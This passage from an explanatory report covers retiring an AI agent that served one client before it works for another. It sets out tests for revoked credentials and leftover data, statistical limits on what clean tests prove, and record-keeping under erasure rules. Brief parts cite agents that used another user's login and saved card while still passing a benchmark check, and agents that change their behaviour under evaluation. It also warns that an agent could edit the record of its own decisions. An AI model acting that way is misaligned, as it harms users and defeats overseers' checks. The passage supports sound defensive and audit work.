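| Try every old key and token with a harmless request | The service refuses it and logs the refusal | The service is offline, or gives the same error for every request |
| Ask for Alder's facts, directly and indirectly | Neither the stores nor the agent's prompts contain them | The operator can't inspect a store or the full prompt |
| Look for scheduled jobs and automatic triggers | No unexplained job remains, and nothing acts under the old identity | A service can't list its pending work |

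Alder should try a valid credential at the same moment as the revoked one, because a refusal proves little if the service is refusing everyone. It should repeat the test after the longest possible token lifetime.

Testers can ask directly, "What does Alder pay per tonne?", or indirectly, "What price should we offer this packaging supplier?" or "Which suppliers tolerate late payment?" They should ask an instance that has never served Alder the same questions. If both agents suggest 20 days, it may be a common guess, but if only the reassigned agent does, some of Alder's information has probably survived. Testers should also request known records by their identifiers, since the faulty memory service let agents bypass search that way.

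The final check should compare the agent's answers with its prompts, its actions and the accounts it could have changed. A study by So and colleagues found 29 runs in which the agent used another user's login and still passed the benchmark's official check. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card. The final check should also confirm that material the operator wants to keep is still there, as *MemSecBench* (2026) does after it removes a harmful memory. An empty store would pass every test for Alder's prices, but the operator's own guidance might have been deleted too.

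Scheduled work needs the longest monitoring. The hypothetical payment is due on Wednesday, so Alder should expect activity that day if it allowed the payment. A quarterly report could run three months later, so Alder should keep an alert on the retired identity for at least that long.

"Unknown" should stay in the report until somebody obtains evidence. Counting it as a pass would favour the services that keep the worst records.

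Passing every check still doesn't prove that the information is gone. If an agent leaks nothing in *n* independent questions, the true leak rate for questions of that kind could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as about

*3 ÷ n*

After 300 clean answers, that limit is 1%. If Birch's staff ask 1,000 similar questions a year, ten leaks would be consistent with the test, and other kinds of question could produce leaks more often. Questions also can't rule out copies in backups or in the model's weights. According to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so inspecting stores and logs deserves more weight than the agent's answers.

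### Erasing data and keeping records of decisions

The clean-up can destroy evidence that Alder will later need. If the invented agent delayed a supplier's payment in March and the supplier sues two years later, Alder will need the finance director's email, the agent's notes and the rule that applied that day to explain the delay. The Sprinto column points out that a snapshot of the agent's final settings shows only how it was set up on its last day.

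*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) explains that American lenders have to state the specific factors behind a refusal, so they need to know which retrieved documents contributed to it. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, according to *Right to History* (2026). An agent that pays invoices may well fall outside that class.

Keeping everything in the logs also creates a problem. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging excessive information about deletion requests. The paper advises organisations to keep deleted data out of logs, store only what is essential and set an expiry date for old entries.

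| Method | What it can explain two years later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed archive: encrypted prompts, documents and actions | What the agent did and what it had read | It still contains the data Alder wanted erased |
| Minimal log: times, actions, approvals and version numbers | What happened and who approved it | It may not explain why |
| Fixed retention period: full records until a set date | Everything before that date, nothing afterwards | The dispute may begin after the date |

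The operator can make a sealed archive unreadable by destroying its master key, much as Linera does with memories. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), whether that satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and whether the remaining labels can identify people.

A minimal log can include a fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from its contents. If someone later produces the contract, the fingerprint shows whether it is the version the agent read. Fingerprinting short values is unsafe, because someone who knows that a price lies between £100.00 and £999.99 can compute the fingerprints of all 90,000 possible prices and find the match. The log should therefore contain fingerprints of whole documents, computed with a secret value mixed in.

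In the invented case, a combination is best. The operator keeps a minimal log, and Alder receives the full evidence, since most of it came from Alder's own files. Both sides set an end date for keeping their records, based on the time limit for bringing a claim, and pause deletion of the relevant records if a dispute begins. The main drawback is that Alder has to store material it might have preferred to delete.

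The operator may object that it also needs evidence to defend itself, and that Alder could lose or alter the only copy. An independent archive can meet that objection by holding an encrypted copy that opens only when Alder and the operator each supply a key, or when a court orders it. If that is too expensive, the operator's legal staff could hold the copy, but nobody who works on Birch's account should have access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary logs don't guarantee completeness or reveal tampering, so they won't do here.

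The agent must not be able to read or write to the archive. If it could read the archive, the archive would be another memory store, and a question from Birch about packaging prices could bring Alder's contract back into the prompt. Write access would let the agent alter the record of its own decisions. If a dispute requires an AI to search thousands of pages, the archive's holder can start a separate instance with no access to Birch's systems, then retire it and clear its stores when the work is finished.
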